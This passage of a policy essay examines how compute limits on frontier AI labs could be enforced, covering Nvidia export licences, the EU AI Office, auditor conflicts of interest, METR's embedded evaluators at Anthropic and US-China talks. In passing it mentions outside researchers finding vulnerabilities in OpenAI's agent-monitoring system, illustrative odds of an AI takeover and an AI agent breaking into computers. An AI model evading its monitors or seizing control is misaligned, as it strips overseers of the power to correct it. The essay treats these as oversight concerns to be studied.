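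The quality of the checks is more worrying. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* describes a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a company that passed the bureau's review. Reporters found no staff or equipment at its address near Beijing, and the building's managers had no record of the company. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

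For months, Beijing limited the trade more than Washington did. In July, Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China let in the first deliveries in August, again case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, but by 17 November it had stopped shipping them and hadn't said why. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

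### What a licensor stands to lose

Refusing a licence can cost the government money. If it collected 25 per cent of that $2.4 billion, it made about $600 million in one quarter, roughly three times BIS's budget for all of 2025. The bureau's staff work for an administration that negotiated for this money, although they don't keep it themselves.

Diplomacy gives the same administration another reason to approve. A president negotiating with Xi over tariffs can offer chips in return for concessions, and a refusal at the wrong moment might upset the talks. The bureau can judge whether a buyer is suspicious, but it cannot overrule a president who wants a deal.

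Industry pressure doesn't always succeed. Nvidia and AMD lobbied for much more freedom to sell to China than they got. But lawmakers are now asking Kessler whether Nvidia intervened in a smuggling investigation. Huang has since lost his job as chief executive, and House committees arranged for him to brief them in private on 1 December. Brian Mast, the committee chairman who released the licensing data, has proposed a law that would let Congress block exports of AI chips to China, which suggests that he doesn't trust the licensing agency to block them itself.

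BIS is also small. In 2025 it had a budget of about $191 million and between 500 and 600 staff to handle every controlled product, from chips to machine tools. But the penalties it can seek look severe. A wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Without a criminal case, the bureau can fine a violator twice the value of the transaction or about $375,000, whichever is more.

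In practice, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tends to settle for less than the legal maximum. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for shipping $1.1 billion of drives without licences to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The maximum was about $2.2 billion. BIS pointed out that the fine was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's profit on the sales. But a fine of twice the profit deters a company only if it expects to be caught at least half the time, and few smugglers would expect to be caught that often.

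Policy changes can also make enforcement look arbitrary. On 8 December 2025, US prosecutors announced that a Texas businessman had pleaded guilty over a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. On the same day, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy H200s. The two announcements were legally consistent, since smugglers have no licence. But juries and customs officers are harder to convince that a shipment is dangerous when the president has just allowed sales of the same chip.

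### Three weeks in June

The US government acted far more quickly in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's two Mythos-class models, the most capable the company had released. Officials feared what foreign users might do with the models' hacking abilities. The government lifted most of the restrictions within three weeks. Nobody had broken a numerical limit. Officials saw a danger and used their discretion to stop it, as supporters of flexible agencies hope they will.

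The government had little to lose by being strict in this case. It had no share in the sales of the two models, and China gained nothing it could bargain with. The restrictions were also short-lived and easy to reverse. Keeping a profitable American model off the market for a year would have taken more resolve.

Acting so quickly also left the company with little protection. Congress exempted export controls from most of the ordinary law governing agencies, including the usual right to court review. In comments on a federal AI bill, LawAI calls it a serious problem when the government uses powers that were not designed for frontier AI, may be legally questionable, and give the company no due process.

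Within a few months, the same government approved hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese companies and stopped foreigners from using two American models. Each decision may have been right, but a developer wondering whether it could get away with exceeding a compute limit would learn more from the president's current priorities than from the text of the law.

### Thirty-five people in Brussels

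European officials have more distance from the leading American developers because none of these companies is a major part of the economy in Belgium, where the European Commission is based. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

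The fines may not be high enough on their own. Even if the Commission caught and fined every violator, a developer with a turnover of $50 billion would risk a fine of $1.5 billion, which is less than the $2 billion it stood to gain in the earlier worked example. Losing the European market would hurt the developer much more, but to impose that penalty the Commission would have to take the model away from European customers.

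*EU blir världens AI-polis*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that the AI Office has about 145 staff. AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimates that only about 35 of them supervise the most powerful models, and the site puts the number needed at over 150. Recruitment is slow because EU pay scales can't compete with those of AI companies. Evidence from bank supervision suggests that low pay may be a bigger problem than low numbers. States with better-trained and more experienced examiners were stricter, while those with the most examiners per bank weren't noticeably so. A team of 35 supervisors skilled enough for OpenAI to want to hire could therefore do more than 150 less skilled ones, as long as they stayed.

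American pressure is the other difficulty. The Trump administration has objected several times to EU fines on American technology companies, most recently after a fine on Google in July. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the administration might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. Europe relies on the United States for trade and much of its defence, so a Commission official may worry about tariffs the way a state bank supervisor worries about unemployment.

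The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a formal case against a frontier developer in its first four months with these powers. This is weak evidence of leniency, because the first fines under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, came more than a year after the companies' duties began. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring into line models that were on the market before August 2025. Meta will be a better test because it refused to sign the voluntary code that most other Western developers use to show compliance, so the office will have to work out for itself whether Meta has met the same requirements.

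Even a busy AI Office would choose which risks to pursue. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, warned the Commission not to focus on cyberattacks and loss of control because they make headlines, at the expense of all other risks. She has a point, but an office with 35 people can't examine everything. If it spread them evenly across all risks, it might take a long time to address a breach like OpenAI's missing risk tiers.

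### An agency that could say no

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office. The closest is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to make these tests compulsory before release. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline, so a shortage of staff at CAISI could let models be released before testing was complete.

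A bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would use private verifiers instead. The verifiers would monitor the most powerful models and report to CAISI at least twice a year, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece. If they found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block the release. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* says the representatives' later, slimmer bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and adds an emergency power.

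The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would go further. It would let an agency fine a developer for releasing a model without adequate safeguards, bar it from releasing any more until it fixed the problem, and in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. The agency could act if the developer hadn't published its risk reports or commissioned an independent evaluation, or if the evaluator was biased, unqualified or short of time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. Other fines, such as for failing to report an incident, would rise with repeated violations and with the developer's worldwide revenue.

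In November Amodei extended the idea from release to development. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wants a 60- to 90-day wait before a new frontier model can help build the next one, and that a qualified agency could lengthen it. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

These proposals differ in what happens if the agency does nothing, perhaps because it is busy or reluctant to upset anyone.

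| Arrangement | How it stops a developer | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory CAISI test | It can't, except by delaying release until a deadline | The model goes on sale |
| Obernolte–Trahan bill | An attorney general persuades a court | The model goes on sale |
| Anthropic's June framework | Agency order or lawsuit | The model goes on sale |
| Amodei's waiting period | Automatic for 60 to 90 days, then at the agency's discretion | The model can help build its successor |
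| Chip export licence | No shipment without a licence | The chips stay where they are |

Of these arrangements, only a licence keeps work blocked when the agency does nothing. A lenient official has to sign an approval, and that approval may appear in a committee's data release, as the bureau's did. In the other cases, she can be lenient just by letting a deadline pass. The drawback of a licence is that a slow or hostile agency can stop harmless work without giving a reason, and a company with thousands of idle chips would soon complain to its senator.

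### Who checks the agency?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks the regulator is the weakest part of Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei's essay spends pages on aligning AI with human wishes but none on aligning the officials who would control the kill switch. He also expects the large companies to write the rules and use them to keep smaller rivals out. This is Stigler's old worry about regulation, and the thresholds in Anthropic's framework only partly address it. They exempt small developers, but a small company that grew would face rules its larger competitors had helped to draft.

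The June framework offers some protection against an overbearing agency. One option would require the agency to ask a court for every remedy, except perhaps temporary orders in an emergency. Another would let it act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. The agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and a developer could challenge any penalty before a judge.

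These protections would do much less about a lenient agency. If the agency could act on a danger only when the developer or its evaluator had reported it, a lenient evaluator would leave the agency unable to act. A developer could challenge a fine, but the framework gives nobody a right to challenge a decision not to impose one. American courts are unlikely to supply that right, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to act against a violation. The equal-treatment rule might help a rival that had obeyed the limit, if it could show standing and was willing to sue its own regulator.

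Bank supervision has a modest check of this kind. When a failed bank costs the insurance fund enough, the supervisor's inspector general must investigate the cause of the loss and publish a report on how the supervisor handled the bank. GAO used these reports to show that supervisors had known about problems and delayed acting. The reports come only after the money is lost, and they carry no penalties. For compute, the law could require such a report whenever the agency did not issue a fine within the 60 days suggested earlier. The report would then usually come well before any failure.

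## Can an auditor be strict with the company that pays it?

An agency that relies on auditors to report breaches can't punish breaches the auditors leave out. In most industries a company chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. Four economists tested how much this matters by changing the arrangement for some factories in western India and leaving it alone for others.

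### Smoke readings in Gujarat

Since 1996, after an order from its High Court, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private environmental auditor every year. The auditor measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains and reports to the state pollution board, which can close a plant or cut off its electricity. As safeguards, the board certified auditors and could revoke their certification, and an auditor could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But each plant chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee.

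Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the board on 473 plants. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed the rules for them:

- The plants lost the right to choose. Each got an auditor at random.
- The auditors' pay came from a common pool instead of from the plant.
- The fee was flat, fixed in advance, and high enough to cover proper measurements.
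- Engineers went back to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and took the same readings again.

In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old rules, the auditors' figures clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

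The plants then reduced their pollution modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants.

Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time. They were much more truthful about the plants under the new rules than about the plants that had hired them directly. The experiment therefore worked by changing how the same auditors behaved, rather than by replacing crooked auditors with honest ones.

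But Duflo and colleagues made the changes together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. The re-checks might have produced nearly all of the effect even if plants had gone on choosing their auditors, or random assignment might have been enough without the re-checks. The researchers also helped run the new system and find money for it, and a state agency might do this less carefully. Two years is also a short time for auditors and plants to find new ways of colluding. The board was still convinced enough to adopt random assignment across the state in 2015.

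The fall in pollution also depended on the board's willingness to punish. A plant has little reason to fear a truthful report if nobody will act on it, and the dirtiest plants, which cleaned up most, were the ones the board was most likely to punish. An accurate audit of a compute limit would also do little good if the agency receiving it forgave every breach.

### Emissions tests and the garage down the road

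New York drivers can choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Drivers want a certificate and can go elsewhere if they don't get one, so a garage with many competitors has more to lose by being strict.

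This wasn't an experiment. Areas with many garages may have cleaner cars, and researchers can allow for a car's age and model but not for every difference. Still, the finding about lost customers supports the obvious explanation.

Bennett and colleagues argue that the temptation to be lenient is greatest where rules restrict competition on price. If every garage has to charge about the same, leniency is one of the few things it can offer that its rivals don't. A flat fee probably helped in Gujarat because the plants couldn't choose their auditors. If an AI law fixed auditors' fees but let companies choose their auditors, the auditors might compete by being lenient.

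Regulators can sometimes detect this kind of leniency from the figures alone. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found far fewer emissions results just above the legal limit than just below it. When a state tightened its standard, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately, even though a new standard doesn't immediately make cars cleaner.

An agency could look for the same pattern in compute reports. If five companies reported every two weeks, the agency would have 130 figures a year. If the cap were 15 per cent and most of the figures were between 14 and 15 per cent, the agency should probably send somebody to count again. It couldn't fine anyone on this evidence, because a company that planned its research carefully would also end up just below the cap.

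### What each of the changes does

Suppose an auditor has ten clients, each worth $1 million a year in profit. If it reports that one of them has broken a limit, that client leaves and the auditor loses $1 million a year. If the auditor hides the breach and a re-check exposes it, the agency strikes the auditor off and it loses all ten clients. The auditor therefore does better by reporting the breach if the chance of exposure is above one in ten.

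An auditor of frontier AI would have fewer clients, since there are only a handful of leading developers. With three clients, the chance of exposure would have to be above one in three. So if companies choose their auditors, a compute limit needs far more re-checking than a rule covering hundreds of factories. If the agency assigns the auditors instead, an auditor loses nothing by reporting a breach, and even rare re-checks may be enough as long as the company isn't offering bribes.

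Paying auditors from a common pool keeps companies from using audit fees to influence them. A company that pays its auditor directly can pay more for a friendly report, or cut the fee until the auditor can't afford to look closely. It may be able to reward a friendly report even if the agency assigned the auditor, for instance by giving the auditor's consulting business a contract. A pool only helps if the law also bans such contracts.

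Random assignment works less well in a small field. Gujarat had plenty of people who could measure smoke, but few organisations can audit a frontier AI company. If only two are qualified, a company will soon know both of them well. An auditor may also hope that the company will hire her one day, no matter who assigned her to the audit.

Re-checking works only when two people can measure the same thing separately. They can do this for the dust in a chimney, but nobody knows how to measure the risk that people will lose control of a model, so two evaluators could disagree about that risk without either being lenient. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute.

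Measuring chip-hours is much more like measuring smoke. A second auditor could take the same fortnight's logs and should get almost the same total, though the two might still disagree about which jobs were capabilities research. The evidence from Gujarat is therefore probably more relevant to auditing a compute limit than to most of the AI evaluations that companies commissioned in 2026.

### Six desks at Anthropic

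In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). They would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared the evaluators with the supervisors who work inside some banks.

Anthropic set out its terms a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The first team comes from METR, the non-profit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants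 s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals, though the company says it will generally try to share it when it matters enough. The team can't discuss its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

METR decides what to publish about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic can't veto it. But Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may publicly call a redaction unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

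These rules suit a safety review better than a compute limit. Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive material it can't share publicly. Under such rules, an auditor might find that a company had used 18 per cent of its compute for capabilities research when the cap was 15, but be unable to publish the figure. A compute law would have to bar the company from redacting the figure that the limit applies to.

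Other evaluators have weaker rights than METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic is building three tiers of access, and only METR has reached the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

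Anthropic also says that an evaluator needs expertise, independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. SecureBio doesn't yet have that freedom. Anthropic says it keeps a right of approval over new evaluators while they learn how its models work, and that it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

### Working for nothing

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, which removes the simplest reason for an auditor to be lenient. It is funded by donations and says it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. METR still isn't entirely independent of the companies, which provide access and tokens (here, free use of their models) that it needs for its research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

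Access may matter more than money. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because they noticed gaps in the data. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI redacted non-public information and that the two groups edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from the company. The groups stand by their findings and say they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also say that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after a serious incident influenced some of their decisions about what to write and redact.

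This admission was unusually honest, and the worry was reasonable, because the public may be worse off if a harsh report means that no outsider investigates the next accident. METR has the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat, except that it would lose access to the company rather than a fee. A law that gave evaluators a right of entry would solve this problem, but donors can't.

Accenture, the consulting company, has a more conventional conflict of interest. In September, Anthropic named Accenture's AI business, Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator, and was still working out what Faculty could see and publish. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each agreed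 to commit at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. If that is right, Accenture's evaluators will be judging an important business partner. The people managing the partnership will care about it a lot, even though a billion dollars isn't much to a company of Accenture's size.

OpenAI agreed in September that outside assessors should have "editorial independence", but by mid-October it had not presented a plan for embedding them, Tom's Hardware reports. OpenAI let one employee each from METR and Redwood spend three weeks attacking the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents, and they found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's summary of 22 October. Inviting them shows that OpenAI wanted more than praise, but a company can control a three-week test with a fixed subject much more easily than a permanent team that can look wherever it likes.

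The terms also depend heavily on the companies' goodwill. Reuters' sources say that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October, and that Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October. Anthropic says this doesn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI says it isn't seeking approval over whole reports. If Anthropic did loosen its terms in three days, it could presumably tighten them as quickly. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, have signed a letter in which evaluators ask for control of their findings, broad access and protection against retaliation.

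### A factor of just under two

METR has already contradicted Anthropic in public. In August, Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was only just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR used one of the leading indicators in the private version to calculate that research was going 1.97 times as fast.

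The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but its readers would have pictured a smaller number. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, when Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public, an especially bad time for the company to have a dispute about safety.

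This is good evidence that an evaluator can be strict with a company that invited it in, but it is only one case, and METR had no fee to lose. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also says this work began before the embedded team's and is separate from it, so the new arrangement can't explain METR's strictness.

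Outsiders can't easily check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it might help other developers speed up. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thinks they were the right decision.

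He may well be right, since a report that taught every laboratory how to go faster would work against safety. But the Gujarat system relied on engineers who repeated the measurements. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can do that here, so readers have to trust METR. A second evaluator with the same access could re-check the work without publishing any secrets, though Anthropic would then have to trust two organisations instead of one.

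### An accord without a penalty

The White House accord of 29 September extends outside auditing to more companies, but its terms are less demanding. Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company is to set up internal controls, have an internal team check that they work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and assign a committee of independent directors to oversee the reports.

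The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. The National Law Review points out that the accord also doesn't specify who counts as independent, what the auditor must test or what qualifications it needs, and doesn't require anyone to publish the results. No government body selects or approves the auditors. A company could hire an inexperienced firm, pay it well, give it only a week for the audit, and keep the report private without clearly breaking the accord.

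The directors may help enforce a compute limit, because they could be embarrassed or sued if they ignored a serious warning. A written report will therefore worry them more than a rumour would. But they have a duty to the company, whose owners may gain from exceeding the limit.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more optimistic. It argues that public promises give the Federal Trade Commission something to enforce, since the commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. That might catch a company that promised an audit and never hired an auditor, but it would be less useful against one that hired a lenient auditor, because that company would have kept its promise. Cato also says that nobody knows which sanctions the government could use, or whether a good audit would protect a company from them, and it worries that officials could punish companies more or less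 as they liked.

### Laws for auditors

A law that requires audits, as Illinois's SB 315 does, prevents a company from going without an auditor. But Gujarat's factories were also legally required to hire auditors, and most of the violators still passed. The important clauses in an audit law are the ones that set who picks the auditor, who pays and who checks the work.

California's AB 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. This would help a company's customers find out whether its auditor had a bad record, and it might let the state remove the worst auditors. But it resembles the certification that Gujarat already had, so it probably wouldn't be enough while companies could still choose the most lenient auditor on the register.

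California's SB 813 goes further. As introduced in 2025, the state attorney general would license private bodies to certify AI systems, and could withdraw the licence of any that did the job badly. Certification would be voluntary, but developers who passed would get a legal defence if someone later sued them for injury or property damage.

The legal defence is meant to encourage developers to take part, but it also makes a lenient certifier more valuable to them. Suppose a certificate would save a developer $100 million in lawsuits. If the developer can choose its certifier, it would pay a few million more for one that was likely to approve it. For the certifier, the threat of losing its licence has to outweigh that extra money, and the attorney general would have to discover the leniency before acting on it.

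SB 813 draws on an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would set the results they wanted, such as a maximum accident rate. They would license private regulators that could show they achieved those results, and require every AI company to buy regulation from one of them. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and take away the licences of those that failed. Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators could attract experts and keep up with technology in a way governments can't.

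In New York's emissions tests, which have much of this structure, the state sets the standard and customers choose between licensed private testers. Bennett and colleagues' results show what can go wrong. The government has to check private regulators closely enough that they would rather lose a customer than their licence. For frequent accidents, like car crashes, it could judge them by their accident rates. That wouldn't work for AI catastrophes, because a careless regulator and a careful one would probably both have a rate of zero until it was too late.

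Compute is easier to check, because the government could recount a sample of the chip-hours a private regulator had approved. Assigning regulators to companies at random would make the system even safer, but it would remove the competition for customers that is supposed to make private regulators improve.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor? | Who pays? | Who re-checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Usually nobody |
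| Gujarat, new rules | Chance | A common pool | Engineers, at a random sample of plants |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Nobody with the same access |
| White House accord | The company | The accord doesn't say | The accord doesn't say |
| Regulatory market | The company, from a licensed list | The company | The government |
| UK AI Security Institute | The company can say no | British taxpayers | Nobody |

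### Tests that a company can refuse

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, often before release, avoids several of these problems. Its staff are civil servants, so a developer can't cut their pay or hire a cheaper institute. But no British law requires a company to hand over a model, so the institute depends on agreements with developers.

Anthropic decided not to submit its model Mythos 5.1 to the institute before release, which broke no rule. A company can have ordinary reasons for skipping a test, such as a tight schedule, and skipping it doesn't mean the model would have failed. Still, Anthropic was calling for more outside scrutiny that autumn than almost any of its competitors. If even Anthropic sometimes skips a voluntary test, a company that had exceeded a compute limit surely would.

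The possibility of refusal can also affect the tests that do take place, because an institute that wants to see a company's next model has a reason to be polite about this one. METR and Redwood had a similar worry about the next accident. The institute's officials may also be polite because the British government wants AI companies to invest in the country. The institute could discourage refusals by publishing a list of the major models it hadn't tested, but to check compliance with a compute limit it would need a legal right to see the logs.

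### Why let companies choose at all?

Companies do know which auditors are competent. Judging whether an auditor understands a cluster of 100,000 chips takes some of the same knowledge as running the cluster, and a government department that hired the cheapest bidder might send people who believed whatever the engineers told them. METR's staff had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before they started working inside the company, so they didn't have to spend their first months learning how it worked.

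Letting companies choose their auditor is also quicker than licensing auditors. Anthropic announced its commitment on 12 September and had a team in the building by 15 October. Writing rules, accepting applications and hearing appeals for a licensing scheme would probably take a year or two. Cato likes the accord partly because companies can choose an auditor without a government licence, which it thinks avoids the common problems of government-run licensing.

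An embedded evaluator may learn secrets that would be very valuable to a rival, so the companies have discussed having their own staff watch evaluators or forbidding evaluators to work at two laboratories at once. Some caution is sensible, and a company that can't choose its auditor will want to know that the auditor's computers are secure. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, for publicly available models, and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

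These reasons justify giving a company some say in who audits it, but not the only say, because an agency could test an auditor's competence and security once and then put it on a list. Speed matters most in the first year, before the list exists. After that, a free choice mainly lets a company avoid the auditors it doesn't like.

A law could let companies object to a few auditors without letting them choose one. Suppose five of six qualified auditors are strict and one is lenient. A company with a free choice can get the lenient one every time. If the agency draws a name at random, the chance is about 17 per cent. If the company may first rule out any two, for security or some other reason, it will rule out strict ones, and the chance rises to 25 per cent. That increase is fairly small, and accepting it lets a company keep out an auditor it really doesn't trust with its secrets. But if there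 were only three auditors, a company that could rule out two would in effect choose its own auditor.

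## Can a national enforcer hold firm while rival states race?

The president's office may tell even an enforcer with honest auditors and a secure job that shutting down the country's best laboratory would let China catch up. This is probably the strongest reason for leniency on compute limits, because an official who believes it will think that punishing a violator endangers the country.

The American lead is fairly short. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that China's top models lagged American ones by "several months or more". President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the US in the lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

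The race with rival states is a better argument against having a limit than against enforcing one. Suppose the company that broke the limit is two months ahead of the next American developer and six months ahead of China. If the government stops its training for six months, the second company takes the lead, and the country loses about two months of its lead over China. A limit that slowed every American company could shrink that lead by much more.

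### Strict or lenient?

Suppose two states have agreed on the same compute limit and each polices its own companies. The table shows what each would gain from being strict or lenient, in invented units, with state A's result first.

| | B is strict | B is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is lenient** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states prefer 3 to 1, because if both are lenient they race each other and run a greater risk of disaster. But each state gains by being lenient, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it makes both enforcers lenient, whereas the one in Kofman and Lawarree's model kept the two inspectors honest.

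The result can change if the states face the same choice every quarter. Suppose each says it will stay strict until it sees the other being lenient, and will then be lenient for good. A state that turns lenient gets 4 a quarter until its rival notices and responds, and 1 a quarter after that. A state that stays strict gets 3 a quarter. If w is the chance that the race is still undecided a quarter later, and the rival takes k quarters to notice and respond, staying strict pays when

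w^k ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 1/3

With w at 0.8, mutual strictness is stable if each state detects and responds to the other's leniency within four quarters. With w at 0.5, they must do so within one quarter, and with w below a third, even that is too slow. A government that expects the next few months to decide the race has little reason to fear its rival's response next year.

Giving up on the agreement for good is drastic, since one false alarm would end it. Lifland and colleagues suggest a milder response for their proposed limit on risk. The United States would set the limit at a level it could achieve alone, respond in kind if China adopted similar rules, and relax the limit if China sped up. In their illustrative figures, AI development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation could reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United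 States ahead of China. That is still a terrible risk, but in this example reducing it much further would probably mean giving up the lead.

If a government relaxes its limit because a rival state has sped up, it should publish a new number that applies to every company. Its enforcer can then stay strict about the new limit, and the rival state can see what has changed. If the government quietly excuses one company instead, the rival state has to guess how far the leniency goes.

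The payoffs also depend on what governments believe about the danger. If officials thought an unrestrained laboratory was likely to cause a disaster at home, being lenient might be worth only 2, even against a strict rival. Each state would then prefer to be strict as long as it expected the other to be. Non-binding talks could help in that case by persuading both governments that the danger is real and that the other agrees.

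### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September to hold such talks. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text calls them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The texts are otherwise much the same. The two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording.

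In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Chinese state news agency report that Xi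 had called for both countries to keep AI under human control.

Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen came three days after the United States tightened its chip export rules. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told The Straits Times that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI and chips (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

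None of these announcements includes a compute limit, an inspector or a penalty. The incident channel comes closest to letting each country monitor the other, but it depends on what each chooses to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. He thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in either country is a likely trigger. If a company exceeded a compute limit without causing harm, the two governments would probably have no reason to use the channel.

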